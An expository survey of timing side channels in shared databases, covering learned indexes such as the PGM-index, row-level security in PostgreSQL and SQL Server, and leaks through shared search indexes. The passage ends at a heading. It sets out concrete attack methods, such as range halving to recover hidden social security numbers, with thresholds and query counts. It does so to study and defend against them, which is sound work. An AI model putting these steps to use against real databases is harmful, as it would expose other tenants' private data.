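# Information leakage through learned components shared by database tenants

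## Shared learned components and what an attacker can observe

A database that several customers share can leak information from one to another even when its access control works as designed. Suppose two online retailers, Alder and Birch, rent space in the same cloud database. The provider keeps both firms' orders in one table, sorted by time of purchase, and Alder can read only its own. An analyst at Alder looks up a few thousand of Alder's orders, spread over the past year, and records how long each lookup takes. Most take about the same time, but lookups of orders from one week in March take a few millionths of a second longer, and remain slower when the analyst repeats them. Alder's sales were ordinary that week, but Birch held a private sale that brought in many orders within a few days, and the part of the database that locates rows works less well where orders are unevenly spaced in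 time. Alder therefore has good reason to think Birch was busy that week, even though it never receives any of Birch's rows.

The leak in this story comes from a statistical model that helps the database locate rows, which the provider fitted to both firms' orders together. Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a real attack of this kind in *Learned-Database Systems Security*, first posted in December 2022. Users of a shared index timed their own lookups to learn about the spread of each other's keys. Most of the experimental evidence on the subject comes from that paper.

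### The parts of a shared database

A tenant is a user, customer or role that shares a database system with others and may read only its own data. *RLS Side Channels* (Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison, 2023) takes its running example from OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. Several clinics of one healthcare organisation share a single table of patients, and a doctor should see only the patients of their own clinic. The older solution was to give each clinic a separate database, which takes more computing and administration. Row-level security, a newer database feature, rewrites each tenant's queries to hide the rows that a policy does not let it see. When a doctor asks for patients named Lucía Lopez, the database adds the condition that the patient's clinic must match the doctor's, and drops every row that fails it.

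A database uses several components to make queries fast. An index is an auxiliary structure that finds the rows with a given key, such as a purchase time or a patient number, without reading the whole table. A query plan is the sequence of operations used to compute an answer, and the query optimizer is the component that chooses it. A good choice depends on an estimate of how much data each step will pass to the next, so the cardinality estimator predicts how many rows each step will produce. For example, to find all orders from customers in one town, looking up each customer's orders through an index is quickest if the town has ten customers, but reading the whole order table once is quicker if it has a million.

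Engineers traditionally designed all these parts by hand, as search trees, summary statistics and cost formulas. A learned component is a part whose behaviour is set by a model fitted to stored data or past queries, and it affects speed or memory but not the answers to queries. For example, a learned index uses a model of how the keys are distributed to predict where a key is stored.

It may seem odd that a model can be wrong without making the database wrong. In an index, the prediction is only a place to start: the database looks there, compares the key it finds with the key it wants, and searches outwards until it has the right one. A bad prediction costs extra steps. In an optimizer, the model selects among plans that are all correct. According to PostgreSQL's *Planner/Optimizer*, a page from the manual of that widely used open-source database, a query can run in many different ways,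 each of which produces the same set of results. An estimator that predicts ten rows where there are a million leads to a slow plan and a correct answer. (Systems that answer queries approximately, straight from a model, fall outside the definition, since there the prediction is the answer.)

Even when thorough testing shows that every query returns the right rows to the right tenant, a learned component can still leak information, because its speed can vary with data the tenant is not allowed to see.

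### From private data to latency

Information passes from one tenant to another through query latency, the time between sending a query and receiving the answer. The system trains a model on rows or logged queries from all tenants, which sets the model's parameters. In the simplest index, these are just the slope and offset of a straight line. When a tenant later sends a query, the component uses these parameters to make an internal decision, such as where to begin a search or which plan to run. That decision determines how much work the database does, and therefore the latency.

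In a toy index, tenant Alder owns ten rows with keys 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, stored in order at positions 0 to 9. The line "position = key ÷ 10" predicts every position exactly, so every lookup finds its row immediately. Tenant Birch then adds nine rows with keys 41 to 49, and the provider fits a new line to all nineteen rows by least squares. The new line is off by about half a position at Alder's key 10 and about one at key 20, but by nearly four at keys 40 and 50, on either side of Birch's keys. If each position of error adds one comparison, Alder's lookups are slowest at 40 and 50. Alder can therefore infer roughly where another tenant's rows lie, even though it has queried only its own keys and received only its own rows.

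Any link in the chain may fail. If a provider trains a separate model for each tenant, there is no shared training set. The parameters of a coarse model fitted to billions of rows may hardly change when one tenant's data change. An optimizer that chooses among a handful of plans will often choose the same plan after a small change in its parameters, which leaves the latency unchanged. Even when the latency does change, the difference may be too small to detect among the ordinary fluctuations of a busy server. A convincing demonstration has to show that every link holds on a running system, because showing that a model depends on private data establishes only the early links.

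Schuster and colleagues trace the added weaknesses of learned components to two root causes. The first is added information flow. Through its training data, the model connects some users' data and activity to decisions that affect others, a connection that was weaker or absent in the hand-designed component. The second is reduced robustness. A model that performs well on typical data can perform terribly on data constructed by an adversary, whereas a hand-designed structure usually has a limit on how badly it can perform. Their example is an attack that makes an index's memory grow exponentially and crashes it in seconds. This attack reveals nothing about other users' data, and of the two causes, only added information flow concerns leakage.

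They turned this analysis into a framework for finding vulnerabilities and applied it to a broad range of components that database researchers were exploring. They then built working exploits for three of the vulnerabilities they found: the memory attack, one that recovers other users' key distributions from an index, and one that recovers past queries from a database that learns from them. For the remaining components, they used the framework to argue that information can flow, but did not measure how much.

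The paper also makes a stronger general claim, that data leakage is inherent in systems whose learned component several parties share. It is hard to dispute that some information flows, because a shared model is useful to Birch only if it adapts to Birch's data or queries. The claim leaves open whether the flow is ever large enough for another tenant to use. The ordinary index or estimator that the model replaces also depends on stored data, and the paper describes the difference in attack surface between learned and non-learned versions as often subtle.

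### The attacker

The attacker is a tenant with an account who sends queries that the access policy permits and measures how long they take. Dar and colleagues describe this attacker for ordinary databases, and their limits also suit databases with learned components. The attacker cannot break into the database or the operating system, watch which parts of storage the system reads, or eavesdrop on other tenants' queries or answers. With a learned component, the attacker also cannot see the model's parameters or predictions. Many databases offer a command that prints the chosen plan and the estimated row counts, and a tenant who may use it on a shared model has a much easier task. The attacker considered here cannot use that command and can observe only how long its own queries take.

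A learned component's output goes to another part of the database, which acts on it, and the attacker sees how long the action took. Schuster and colleagues call this a level of indirection. It separates the problem from most research on privacy in machine learning, where an attacker submits an input to a model and reads the output, perhaps with a confidence score. Much of the information in the output is lost before it reaches the attacker. For example, an estimator may predict 4,000 rows or 4,100, and if both lead to the same query plan, the attacker cannot tell them apart.

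The attacker may well know which database software it faces. It can install the same software on its own machine, fill it with data of its choosing, and record the latencies when a given kind of secret is present or absent. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that attackers have similar knowledge of a system's components, partly on the grounds that a configuration is unlikely to stay secret for long. The paper studies nearly the reverse case, in which a model is surrounded by ordinary components, such as filters that remove duplicates from the training data, and shows that those components leak information. It explicitly excludes attacks on models inside caches and databases.

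In a hardware side-channel attack, the attacker runs a program on the same processor as the victim and infers hidden information from the state of shared parts, such as caches and branch predictors. Dar and colleagues exclude this from what their attacker can do. An attacker on a learned component can work remotely, without running a program on the victim's processor, because the information it exploits is stored in the model's parameters, which the database reads on the attacker's behalf.

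### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the strictest standard for isolation. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one party does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees afterwards. For a shared database, this means that a tenant's observations do not depend on other tenants' secrets. For any fixed series of permitted queries from Alder, the answers and latencies that Alder observes must follow the same probability distribution whatever Birch has stored or asked.

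Row-level security aims at this property for answers. Almost no shared system has it for latencies, if only because a busy tenant slows down the others. Rakotonirina and Köpf stress in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* that a violation does not necessarily lead to an attack that recovers the secret. An attacker may be able to recover a secret with few possible values, such as a single yes or no, from one timing, but usually has to combine timings from many runs when the secret has many possible values.

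Rakotonirina and Köpf describe what a timing reveals by grouping the possible secrets that an attacker cannot tell apart. If a program's running time grows with the number of ones in a two-bit secret, the possible secrets fall into three groups: 00 alone, 01 with 10, and 11 alone. An attacker who can measure the exact time learns the group, but cannot separate 01 from 10 by repeating the measurement. Real attackers seldom know the exact time a program should take, because every measurement includes an unknown amount of irrelevant work. Rakotonirina and Köpf therefore also consider an attacker who can only compare the times of different inputs. In the two-bit example, that attacker learns nothing because the secret delays every input by the same amount.

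The same reasoning applies to Alder. If Birch's data slowed all of Alder's lookups equally, Alder would need to know how fast the database was without Birch to notice, which it cannot measure on the live system. The toy index reveals more because Birch's cluster slows some of Alder's lookups more than others, so Alder can use its fast lookups as a baseline for its slow ones.

### Membership advantage

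Noninterference either holds or fails, and for learned components it nearly always fails, so a graded measure is more useful. Membership inference means deciding whether an item, here a past query or a stored row, was in a model's training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the standard test for it. An experimenter draws a training set at random from some population, trains a model on it, and tosses a fair coin. The experimenter then picks an item from the training set if the coin lands heads, or a fresh item from the population if it lands tails. The attacker receives the item, has access to the model, and must say how the coin landed.

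The attacker's membership advantage is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If it correctly identifies 70 of 100 training items but also mistakes 10 of 100 fresh items for training items, its advantage is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Random guessing scores 0, and near-perfect recognition scores close to 1. Both kinds of item come from the same population, so general knowledge of that population does not raise the score. For example, the attacker should gain no advantage from knowing that retailers run stock reports on Mondays, and it gains none, because the model did not leak that fact.

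The only change the test needs for databases is that the attacker gets latencies instead of access to the model. The test also extends to distribution inference, where the attacker tries to learn an overall property of the training data, such as how a tenant's keys are spread, rather than whether one item is in it. The experimenter then tosses the coin to choose between two whole datasets, one with Birch's busy week and one without, and scores the attacker in the same way.

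An attack with a respectable advantage can still be poor. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that attackers need low false-positive rates because most items they might ask about were never in the training set. Suppose Alder lists 1,000 queries that Birch might have run, and Birch ran only one of them. With the rates above, Alder flags about 100 queries that Birch never ran and has a 70% chance of flagging the real one. Nearly all the flagged queries are wrong, so the true-positive and false-positive rates are worth reporting separately.

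Yeom and colleagues connect the advantage to two properties of training. One is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor, written e^ε. For the closely related case of training sets that differ in the value of one item, they prove that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. With ε = 0.1 that is about 0.11, but from ε = 0.7 upwards the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the advantage. The other property is overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on fresh data. They show that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, though an attack can also succeed without it. In most uses of machine learning, engineers already try to reduce overfitting for reasons other than privacy. A learned index is an exception because it has to find the same keys it was fitted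 on, so engineers want a close fit to those keys and have little reason to avoid it.

### How many timings an attack needs

Latency is noisy, and one slow lookup means little. The attacker therefore repeats its query and averages. How often it must do so depends on the size of the gap compared with the noise:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² s² / D²

Here n is the number of timings, and the gap D is the difference in average latency between queries when the secret is present and when it is absent. The noise s is the standard deviation of a single timing, or roughly how far timings stray from their average. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the bell curve and depend on the rates of false alarms and misses, respectively, that the attacker will tolerate. Lower rates give larger values. Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model* gives the formula for a test that looks for a difference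 in either direction. An attacker who knows that the secret makes queries slower needs only the one-sided version, for which WISE's *Power*, a teaching page on statistics, gives the value 1.645 at an error rate of 5%.

The average of n independent timings differs from its true value by about s/√n. The attacker sets a threshold between the two expected averages and concludes that the secret is present if the measured average is above that threshold. To keep false alarms rare, the threshold must be z₁ × s/√n above the lower expected average, and to keep misses rare, it must be z₂ × s/√n below the upper one. These distances add up to the gap D between the expected averages, so D = (z₁ + z₂) s/√n, and solving for n gives the formula.

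Suppose Birch's busy week slows one of Alder's lookups by D = 2 microseconds, and single timings vary with s = 20 microseconds. Alder accepts a 5% rate of each kind of error, so z₁ + z₂ = 3.29. The number of timings Alder needs is (z₁ + z₂)²s²/D², which is about 10.8 × 100, or 1,083 after rounding up from the unrounded values. If each lookup takes a millisecond, the timings take about a second, and the test has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A single timing with the best threshold would have an advantage of about 0.04. Halving the gap to 1 microsecond quadruples the number of timings to about 4,330.

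The formula assumes a calibrated threshold, meaning that Alder already knows what both averages should be. If Alder must also measure the baseline, it needs two sets of timings, each twice as large, or four times as many timings in total. The formula also assumes that the timings are independent and that conditions stay the same. But repeating a query can leave its data in fast memory, which changes the latency Alder is measuring, and the provider may retrain the model before Alder has finished. A calibration error is worse than noise because averaging does not reduce it. If the server is 3 microseconds slower today than when Alder calibrated, Alder's average will almost always be above the threshold, and Alder will conclude that Birch had a busy week even if it did not.

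Network distance also adds noise to timing measurements. *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Wallach and Riedi, 2009) reports that an attacker who filters out network delays can measure events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the Internet, and to within about 100 nanoseconds on a local network. At those accuracies, Alder's 2 microseconds would be too small to measure across the Internet but easily measurable on a local network. A tenant of a cloud database can often rent a machine in the same data centre.

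### Stored data and past operations

Birch has two kinds of secret in the database: the data it stores now, such as its orders, and its past activity, including the rows it deleted and the queries it ran. Access policies mostly cover the stored data, and a system can protect either kind while exposing the other.

Computer scientists studied this separation long before learned components existed. Naor and Teague's *Anti-persistence* (2001) considers data structures whose memory layout reveals more than their interface does. The crudest example is a word processor that silently keeps old versions of a document. The layout of a history-independent data structure reveals its current contents but nothing about the operations that produced them. Someone who inspects the memory of a history-independent file system can see which files exist, but not whether another file existed last week or which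 of two files came first. Weak history independence holds against an observer who looks once, and strong history independence holds against one who looks repeatedly. A tenant who times queries month after month resembles the repeated observer, but sees far less than the full memory.

If the provider refits a learned index from scratch on the current keys, using a method that ignores the order in which they arrived, the index's parameters depend only on the current contents. Such an index can satisfy history independence and still leak stored data, as the toy index did. If the provider doesn't refit the model after Birch deletes its nine rows, the line keeps the slope those rows gave it, and Alder's lookups still reflect the deleted rows.

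Row-level policies don't cover what a query optimizer learns from past queries, because that information isn't stored in a table row. When Birch's staff search for the name of a company they may want to buy, the stored data stay the same, but a model trained on the query log changes. The training window, which is the set of recent queries on which the component was last retrained, limits the exposure. If the provider trains the model from scratch each time, a query stops influencing it once it drops out of the window. If the provider keeps adjusting the old model instead, the query's influence can outlast its log entry.

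## What shared databases leak without any learning

Tenants of an ordinary database, one without learned components, can infer a good deal about one another's data from timing. Under favourable conditions, researchers have recovered entire rows that row-level security was supposed to hide. A learned component therefore adds risk only if it reveals something the ordinary database does not, or if it still leaks after the provider has fixed the ordinary leaks.

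### Why hidden rows take time

To enforce row-level security, the database could check the policy on every row first and then apply the tenant's own condition to the rows that pass. This order is safe but slow. The policy often depends on information outside the table, such as which clinic a doctor works for, so the database cannot use an index to find the permitted rows. Dar and colleagues calculate that if checking the policy takes 200 microseconds per row, checking 20 million rows would take more than an hour.

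Checking the user's condition before the policy is much faster. If a doctor asks for the patient with a particular ID number, the database can find that row through an index and check the policy on it alone. But the doctor's condition then runs on rows the doctor isn't allowed to see. For example, a condition that divides by a stored number causes an error when the number is zero, and the error message reveals that a hidden row contains a zero. PostgreSQL therefore lets a condition run before the policy only if PostgreSQL's developers have marked the operators in it as leakproof, meaning that they have no side effects, such as error messages, that could reveal their inputs. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *Rules and Privileges*, many simple and common operators qualify, including many equality tests.

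A leakproof operator can still affect how long the query takes. When the tenant's condition runs first, the total is

time = time(query) + time(policy on matches)

The first term is the time needed to find the rows that match the tenant's condition. The second is the time needed to check the policy on those rows, and it grows with the number of matches, including the hidden ones. Suppose a doctor looks up an ID number and gets an empty answer. If no patient has that number, the database never checks the policy. If a patient at another clinic has it, the database checks the policy once and drops the row, so the empty answer arrives later by the time that one check takes.

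PostgreSQL's manual warns that users can time their queries and may learn something about the amount of hidden data or its most common values. It advises anyone worried about such attacks that it is "probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all". Robert Haas, a PostgreSQL developer, discussed on the project's mailing list how users might infer the frequency of a hidden value or the size of a table, and concluded that "the timing attacks seem intractable". Google Cloud's *Introduction to BigQuery row-level security* warns more narrowly that query duration in BigQuery, Google's database service, can leak information about rows at the edge of a storage shard, one of the pieces BigQuery divides a table into.

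### Testing for one hidden value

Dar and colleagues measured the leak on an Amazon-managed cloud PostgreSQL server. They filled a table with 2 million random patient records from five clinics and gave the attacker a doctor's account. Looking up an unassigned ID number took 377 microseconds on average, compared with 890 for a hidden patient's number. The gap is about five times the noise in a single timing, so by the sample-size formula in the previous section, one timing is enough to keep both error rates below 5%.

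In their full attack, the attacker first times lookups of one number known to be absent and one known to be present, and sets a threshold halfway between the two times. The attacker then looks up the target number ten times and compares the fastest time with the threshold. Using the fastest makes sense because other work on the server mostly adds delay. The researchers ran this attack on 100 random numbers every three minutes for 24 hours, while other machines put a fluctuating load on the database. It gave the right answer 99.77% of the time from the same Amazon zone as the database and 99.63% from another zone. Amazon's zones can be up to 100 kilometres apart.

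An attacker who knows that a patient exists can query the patient's ID number together with a condition on age. The query takes longer when the condition holds, so a few more queries narrow down the patient's age. Query time also revealed how many patients had a given age, because it rose linearly with the number of matching rows.

The gap was much smaller in Microsoft's SQL Server, where lookups took 386 microseconds for absent numbers and 404 for hidden ones. With noise of about 40 microseconds, the same formula shows that telling them apart takes about 50 timings at a 5% rate of each error. Dar and colleagues think the two systems differ because SQL Server looks up the doctor's clinic while it is still searching for the patient, whereas PostgreSQL waits until the search has finished. With a policy that consults Microsoft's directory of user permissions, SQL Server's gap grew to about 420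 microseconds. For the query by age, SQL Server checked the policy first, and the number of hidden matches no longer affected the time.

The attack was harder in *On Vulnerability of Access Control Restrictions to Timing Attacks* (Rasin, Herbick and colleagues, 2024), which used PostgreSQL to store 148,654 salary records from San Francisco and let the attacker see only the health department's staff. Each query asked for a salary range that contained five visible rows and between 2 and 232 hidden ones. When the policy only compared the department's name, just one of three other ranges was significantly slower than the range with two hidden rows, and it was not the one with 232. Adding a one-millisecond delay to the policy made the leak obvious. The researchers could then estimate the number of hidden rows from the query time, and got 86 for a range that contained 79.

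The two results are compatible. Rasin and colleagues restarted the server before each run, so their queries started with an empty database cache and took 16 to 22 milliseconds, even with the policy that takes little time to evaluate. Variation in times that long could easily hide the differences of a few hundred microseconds that Dar and colleagues measured. But an attacker would not restart the server, and can usually bring the relevant data into memory by running a query once before timing it. The policy's evaluation time matters more, since the attacker measures it.

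### From single values to whole rows

Testing for one value at a time is of little use when the attacker cannot guess the value. Trying every nine-digit social security number, for example, would take a billion tests. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) greatly reduces this number by testing ranges. PostgreSQL also treats "less than" and "greater than" as leakproof, so a query for all numbers in a range takes longer if the range contains a hidden row. The attacker tests both halves of the full range, discards any half that is empty, and divides the rest again. About 30 halvings narrow a billion possibilities to one.

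Each test in such a long chain must be very reliable. If each test is right 99.9% of the time, the attacker gets through 30 of them without an error about 97% of the time, but at 99% this falls to 74%. An early mistake does the most harm because it discards a large part of the range. Wide ranges help the attacker, though, because they usually contain many rows and so produce the longest delays.

Espiritu and Cash measured how reliable the basic test was on a table of a million patients while other tenants' queries kept the processor busy. They compared two kinds of policy. A lookup policy finds the doctor's clinic in a separate table, which is relatively slow. A session policy reads the clinic from a setting stored with the doctor's connection, which is quick. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers when the attacker runs each query once or eight times, and 50% is no better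 than guessing.

| Processor load from other tenants | Lookup policy, once | Lookup policy, eight times | Session policy, once | Session policy, eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.7 | 95.6 |
| 50% | 99.5 | 99.99 | 57.1 | 71.9 |
| 95% | 96.4 | 99.99 | 50.5 | 60.2 |

Against the lookup policy, a few repetitions overcame even a heavy load. Distance also made the attack only slightly harder. With about 3,000 kilometres between attacker and database and a 50% load, accuracy was 95.5% with one repetition and 99.7% with eight. The session policy was much harder to attack, and on a busy server accuracy was far too low for a chain of 30 tests.

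Using the halving method, Espiritu and Cash recovered 99.99% of a million social security numbers with about 40 million queries in two and a half hours. They estimate that trying every number would have taken 2 billion queries and almost three days. Splitting the work among four parallel processes cut the time to 42 minutes and recovered almost as many numbers. With sixteen processes, the queries overloaded the database and the attack recovered only 8% of the numbers. The method has no advantage when nearly every possible value occurs in the table. For five-digit postal codes, it took twice as many queries as trying each code in turn.

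These lists do not show which social security number belongs with which postal code and age, so the attacker combines conditions. The attacker takes one known number, asks whether any row has that number together with a postal code from the first half of the list, and again divides the half that gives a slow answer. Espiritu and Cash reconstructed all 100,000 rows of a sample this way, with 14.3 million queries in a little over an hour. When they started instead with postal code and age, which many patients share, they recovered only 46% of the rows. PostgreSQL often answers queries with combined conditions by searching several indexes and combining the results, and the time this takes can obscure the extra time the policy adds.

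Espiritu and Cash tested the two stages separately and gave the second stage the correct lists of values, so the 100% figure does not include errors carried over from the first. The whole table was also small enough to stay in memory. The attack is strongest when tenants can write their own database queries. If they can only fill in a form on a website, an attacker can use only the conditions the form allows, and the paper leaves open how much the attack could recover in that case. A limit on the number of queries would make it difficult to copy a whole table, but an attacker interested in one person needs far fewer queries.

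### Leaks through insertions and search scores

An index can leak even without an access policy. A B-tree, the search tree that most databases use as an index, stores keys in sorted order in blocks of limited size. When a tenant inserts a key into a full block, the database splits the block in two, which takes extra time. *The ND2DB attack* (Futoransky, Saura and Waissbein, 2007) used these splits to find other users' keys in MySQL, another widely used database. The attacker inserts consecutive keys and counts how many fit before a split. If the split comes early, the block must already hold someone else's key. The attacker then repeats this on smaller and smaller ranges until it finds the key.

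Insertions that caused a split took 73 milliseconds on average, and the others took 32. Recovering one 64-bit key took about ten minutes and 13,000 insertions. The attack succeeded in all six trials on tables with 1 or 101 keys, but failed in two of five trials with 1,001 keys. It is in most respects cruder than the attacks on row-level security, and the attacker must be able to write to the index. But it is the closest precedent for attacks on learned indexes, because the timing depends on how other people's keys are arranged in a shared structure.

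Search engines can leak information through their results. They usually rank documents with a relevance score that gives more weight to rare words. In a shared index, the engine measures a word's rarity by counting the documents that contain it, including documents the searcher isn't allowed to read. An attacker can therefore add one document containing a word of interest and another containing a random string, then compare their scores. If the word scores lower, some other document contains it too. These counts resemble a very simple model fitted to all tenants' text, but they affect the results as well as the speed.

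Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), showed that this works on commercial services. GitHub, which hosts software code, divided its index into many parts with separate word counts. The researchers needed 104 hours to place a document of their own in each of the 191 parts they found. To avoid spying on real users, they searched for random strings they had planted in their own private documents. In 50 trials, each with 50 planted strings and 50 controls, they made no mistakes. Finding a short string revealed little, because nearly any string of five characters already occurred somewhere on GitHub. False alarms fell below 0.5% only at nine characters.

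Wang and colleagues suggest calculating rarity from public documents as a remedy. Espiritu and Cash found that this is not enough for autocomplete searches, whose scores also depend on which hidden words begin with the letters typed so far. An attacker can use these scores to spell out unknown words letter by letter. In a test on 1,000 emails, Espiritu and Cash recovered every sequence of up to four words in the index in about six hours, although nobody else was changing the collection during the test. They propose limiting autocomplete to words in documents the user may read. Elastic, which makes one of the two search engines they attacked, told them it considered the vulnerabilities a low priority.

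All these attacks recover stored data, but ordinary databases can also reveal past queries. Rasin and colleagues mention earlier work that used differences between cache hits and misses to find out what data others had queried.

### Fixes for row-level security

Dar and colleagues propose making lookups data-oblivious, so that their running time does not depend on the secret data. When a tenant looks up a key that does not exist, their modified PostgreSQL takes the row with the nearest smaller key, checks the policy on it, and discards the result. Absent and hidden keys then require the same work. In tests, their average lookup times differed by less than 100 nanoseconds. The change slows down only lookups of absent keys, and when these made up less than 10% of queries, the database lost less than 10% of its throughput even with a slow policy.

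This fix works only for unique keys, such as patient numbers. An age may match one row or ten thousand, and hiding the difference would make every query as slow as one for the most common age. Dar and colleagues therefore recommend that systems with strict privacy requirements use row-level security only with unique keys. Even then, the fix covers only single-key lookups. A range can contain many rows even when each key is unique, so the fix does not stop the halving method.

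Espiritu and Cash instead change the index so that the search never reaches other tenants' rows. An ordinary index on age mixes all the clinics' patients. A composite index that leads with the tenant sorts patients by clinic and then by age, so the database can go straight to the doctor's own clinic and search for the age there. The provider must also rewrite the policy, because PostgreSQL cannot inspect a policy written as a function and so cannot use the clinic to narrow the search. With either change alone, the attacker's accuracy stayed at 100%, but with both it fell to between 49% and 53%, which is no better than guessing.

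A learned component would do the most additional harm in a database with this protection, because an attacker who can already read whole rows gains little from learning how the keys in those rows are distributed.

The composite index does not suit every database. Some policies depend on complicated rules about each row, which a provider cannot reduce to a tenant number at the front of an index. Each searchable column needs its own composite index, and any column without one remains exposed. Queries also become slower for staff who may see all tenants' data, because patients of the same age are no longer next to each other in the index. The optimizer still uses statistics on all tenants' rows to choose a plan. Espiritu and Cash note that giving each tenant a completely separate index would close the timing channel, but it would bring back the expense that sharing was meant to avoid.

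## How a learned index reveals other tenants' key distributions

The attacks on ordinary databases revealed whether hidden rows exist and what they contain. A learned index can also leak how other tenants' keys are distributed, through lookups that never access another tenant's rows. Schuster and colleagues demonstrated this on one design, the PGM-index, with two sets of synthetic keys.

### Position as a distribution

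An index takes a key and finds its position in sorted order, which depends on how many keys are smaller. Kraska and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, the paper that introduced learned indexes, wrote this as

position = F(key) × N

where N is the number of keys and F is the cumulative distribution function, the fraction of keys that are no larger than the given one. If 30% of a table's 1,000 orders date from before April, the first April order is at about position 300. A model that approximates F can therefore do the work of a search tree. As Kraska and colleagues put it, "indexing literally requires learning a data distribution".

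In a shared index, F describes all tenants' keys together, so a tenant who could read it could subtract its own keys to find the distribution of the others. In the toy index from the first section, keys 40 and 50 are neighbours in Alder's data but have positions 4 and 14 in the shared index, so nine keys from other tenants must lie between them. Timing reveals much less, because Alder sees only how long the database takes to get from the key to the row.

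How that time varies depends on the design. Kraska and colleagues proposed the recursive model index, a hierarchy in which each model selects a model on the level below. The last model predicts a position, and the database then searches a range whose size depends on how wrong the predictions can be. This design does not guarantee speed. The PGM-index limits every prediction error to a fixed number of positions, but that limit may not prevent the leak.

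### The PGM-index

*The PGM-index* (Ferragina and Vinciguerra, 2019) treats each key as a point on a graph, with the key on the horizontal axis and its position on the vertical axis. It covers the points with straight segments, each off by at most ε positions at any key it covers. The provider chooses ε, which is a whole number.

The construction goes through the keys from smallest to largest, extending the current segment as long as some straight line stays within ε of every point in it. When the next key makes that impossible, it stores the line and starts a new segment at that key. This produces the smallest possible number of segments. Each segment takes the same small amount of memory however many keys it covers, so a billion consecutive whole numbers, which fit on one line, take no more memory than a thousand.

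A large table may need thousands of segments, and the database must find the right one for each lookup. The construction therefore collects the first key of every segment into a new, much shorter list and covers that list with segments too. It adds levels this way until one segment remains.

A lookup starts from that top segment. At each level, the segment predicts a position in the list below, and the database searches about 2ε positions around the prediction to find the exact place, which identifies the next segment. The bottom list is the table's keys. With L levels, a lookup takes about L × log₂(2ε) comparisons, which is 4 per level at ε = 8 and 11 per level at ε = 1024.

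The spacing of the keys affects L, and so this cost, by changing the number of segments. Ferragina and Vinciguerra prove that every segment in the smallest set covers at least 2ε keys, because even a flat line can cover that many. This limits the number of segments for any spacing. When the keys are regularly spaced, the segments are much longer and the index is much smaller. In their experiments, the index used less than a ten-thousandth of the memory of a B-tree and was at least as fast.

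The toy index shows the effect. Alder keeps its ten keys from 0 to 90, Birch adds nine, and ε is 1. If Birch's keys are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 85, all nineteen keys are evenly spaced, and the line "position = key ÷ 5" is exact. The index has one segment and one level. If Birch's keys are instead 41 to 49, the index needs three segments:

| Keys covered | Positions | A line that fits |
|---|---|---|
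| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 41, 42 | 0 to 6 | key ÷ 7 − 0.9 |
| 43 to 50 | 7 to 14 | key − 36 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90 | 15 to 18 | key ÷ 10 + 9 |

The first segment cannot include key 43. Its line would have to be at most 5 at key 40 and at least 6 at key 43, so it would rise by at least a third of a position per unit. At key 0, it would be more than eight positions too low.

The three segments start at keys 0, 43 and 60, and a top segment, such as "key ÷ 30", predicts positions in this short list. The index now has two levels, although it holds the same number of keys as before. When Alder looks up key 70, the top segment predicts 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. The database checks the nearby entries and finds the right segment, which starts at 60. That segment gives 70 ÷ 10 + 9 = 16, which is correct. With evenly spaced keys, the database would have needed only the last step.

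The extra level slows all of Alder's lookups, including those of keys far from Birch's. The PGM-index removes most of the clue about location that the single straight line gave in the first section, because the database searches 2ε positions however accurate the prediction is. Alder can still learn that the combined keys are unevenly distributed, but can't easily tell where the unevenness is.

### Why a B-tree does not respond to spacing

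A B-tree lookup compares the wanted key with keys stored in the tree, and each comparison depends only on which of the two is larger. Suppose someone replaces Birch's keys 41 to 49 with nine numbers spread over a range of a million and moves Alder's later keys up to preserve the order. Every comparison has the same result as before, so the database visits the same blocks in the same sequence.

*Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020) describes a B-tree, like a learned index, as an approximation of the keys' cumulative distribution function. If the tree holds every nth key, its error is at most n − 1 positions. The designer chooses n, and the tree needs the same number of entries however the keys are spaced. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, notes that a B-tree behaves identically on sequential user numbers and on highly skewed geographic coordinates.

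A B-tree still reveals other things. Its height depends on the total number of keys, and the ND2DB attack located other users' keys through insertions that split a block. A hand-designed index with no machine learning would also respond to spacing if it used interpolation search. This classical method guesses a key's position from the values at the two ends of a range, and works best when the keys are uniform.

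### The timing experiment

Schuster and colleagues built the PGM-index over two sets of keys of equal size but different distributions. The attacker owned 100 keys and timed lookups of only those keys, with 50 repetitions. The researchers tried eight values of ε and used a B-tree as a control. They kept the sets equal in size to isolate the effect of the distribution, since a larger table can slow any index.

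| Index | First distribution (ns) | Second distribution (ns) | Difference (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-index, ε = 1024 | 191 | 142 | 49 |
| B-tree | 112 | 99 | 13 |
| PGM-index, rebuilt between queries | 330 | 276 | 54 |
| B-tree, rebuilt between queries | 185.2 | 185.5 | −0.3 |

At ε = 1024, the attacker's lookups took 35% longer with the first distribution than with the second. If only key order mattered, B-tree lookup times would not have differed between the distributions, but they differed by 13% for an unknown reason. If the same cause also slowed PGM-index lookups by 13 nanoseconds, the learned index would account for only 36 nanoseconds of the 49-nanosecond difference.

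The processor's cache is a likely cause. Repeated lookups leave parts of an index in fast memory, and how much stays there may vary between the two datasets. When Schuster and colleagues rebuilt the index between queries, every lookup became slower, as expected if less of the index was still in the cache. The timing difference between the datasets disappeared for the B-tree but remained about 50 nanoseconds for the PGM-index, which is good evidence that the learned index causes that difference.

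Later work has added little on timing attacks against learned indexes with guaranteed worst-case speed. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) reviews the known attacks on learned indexes and cites only Schuster and colleagues for attacks of this kind.

### What produces the gap

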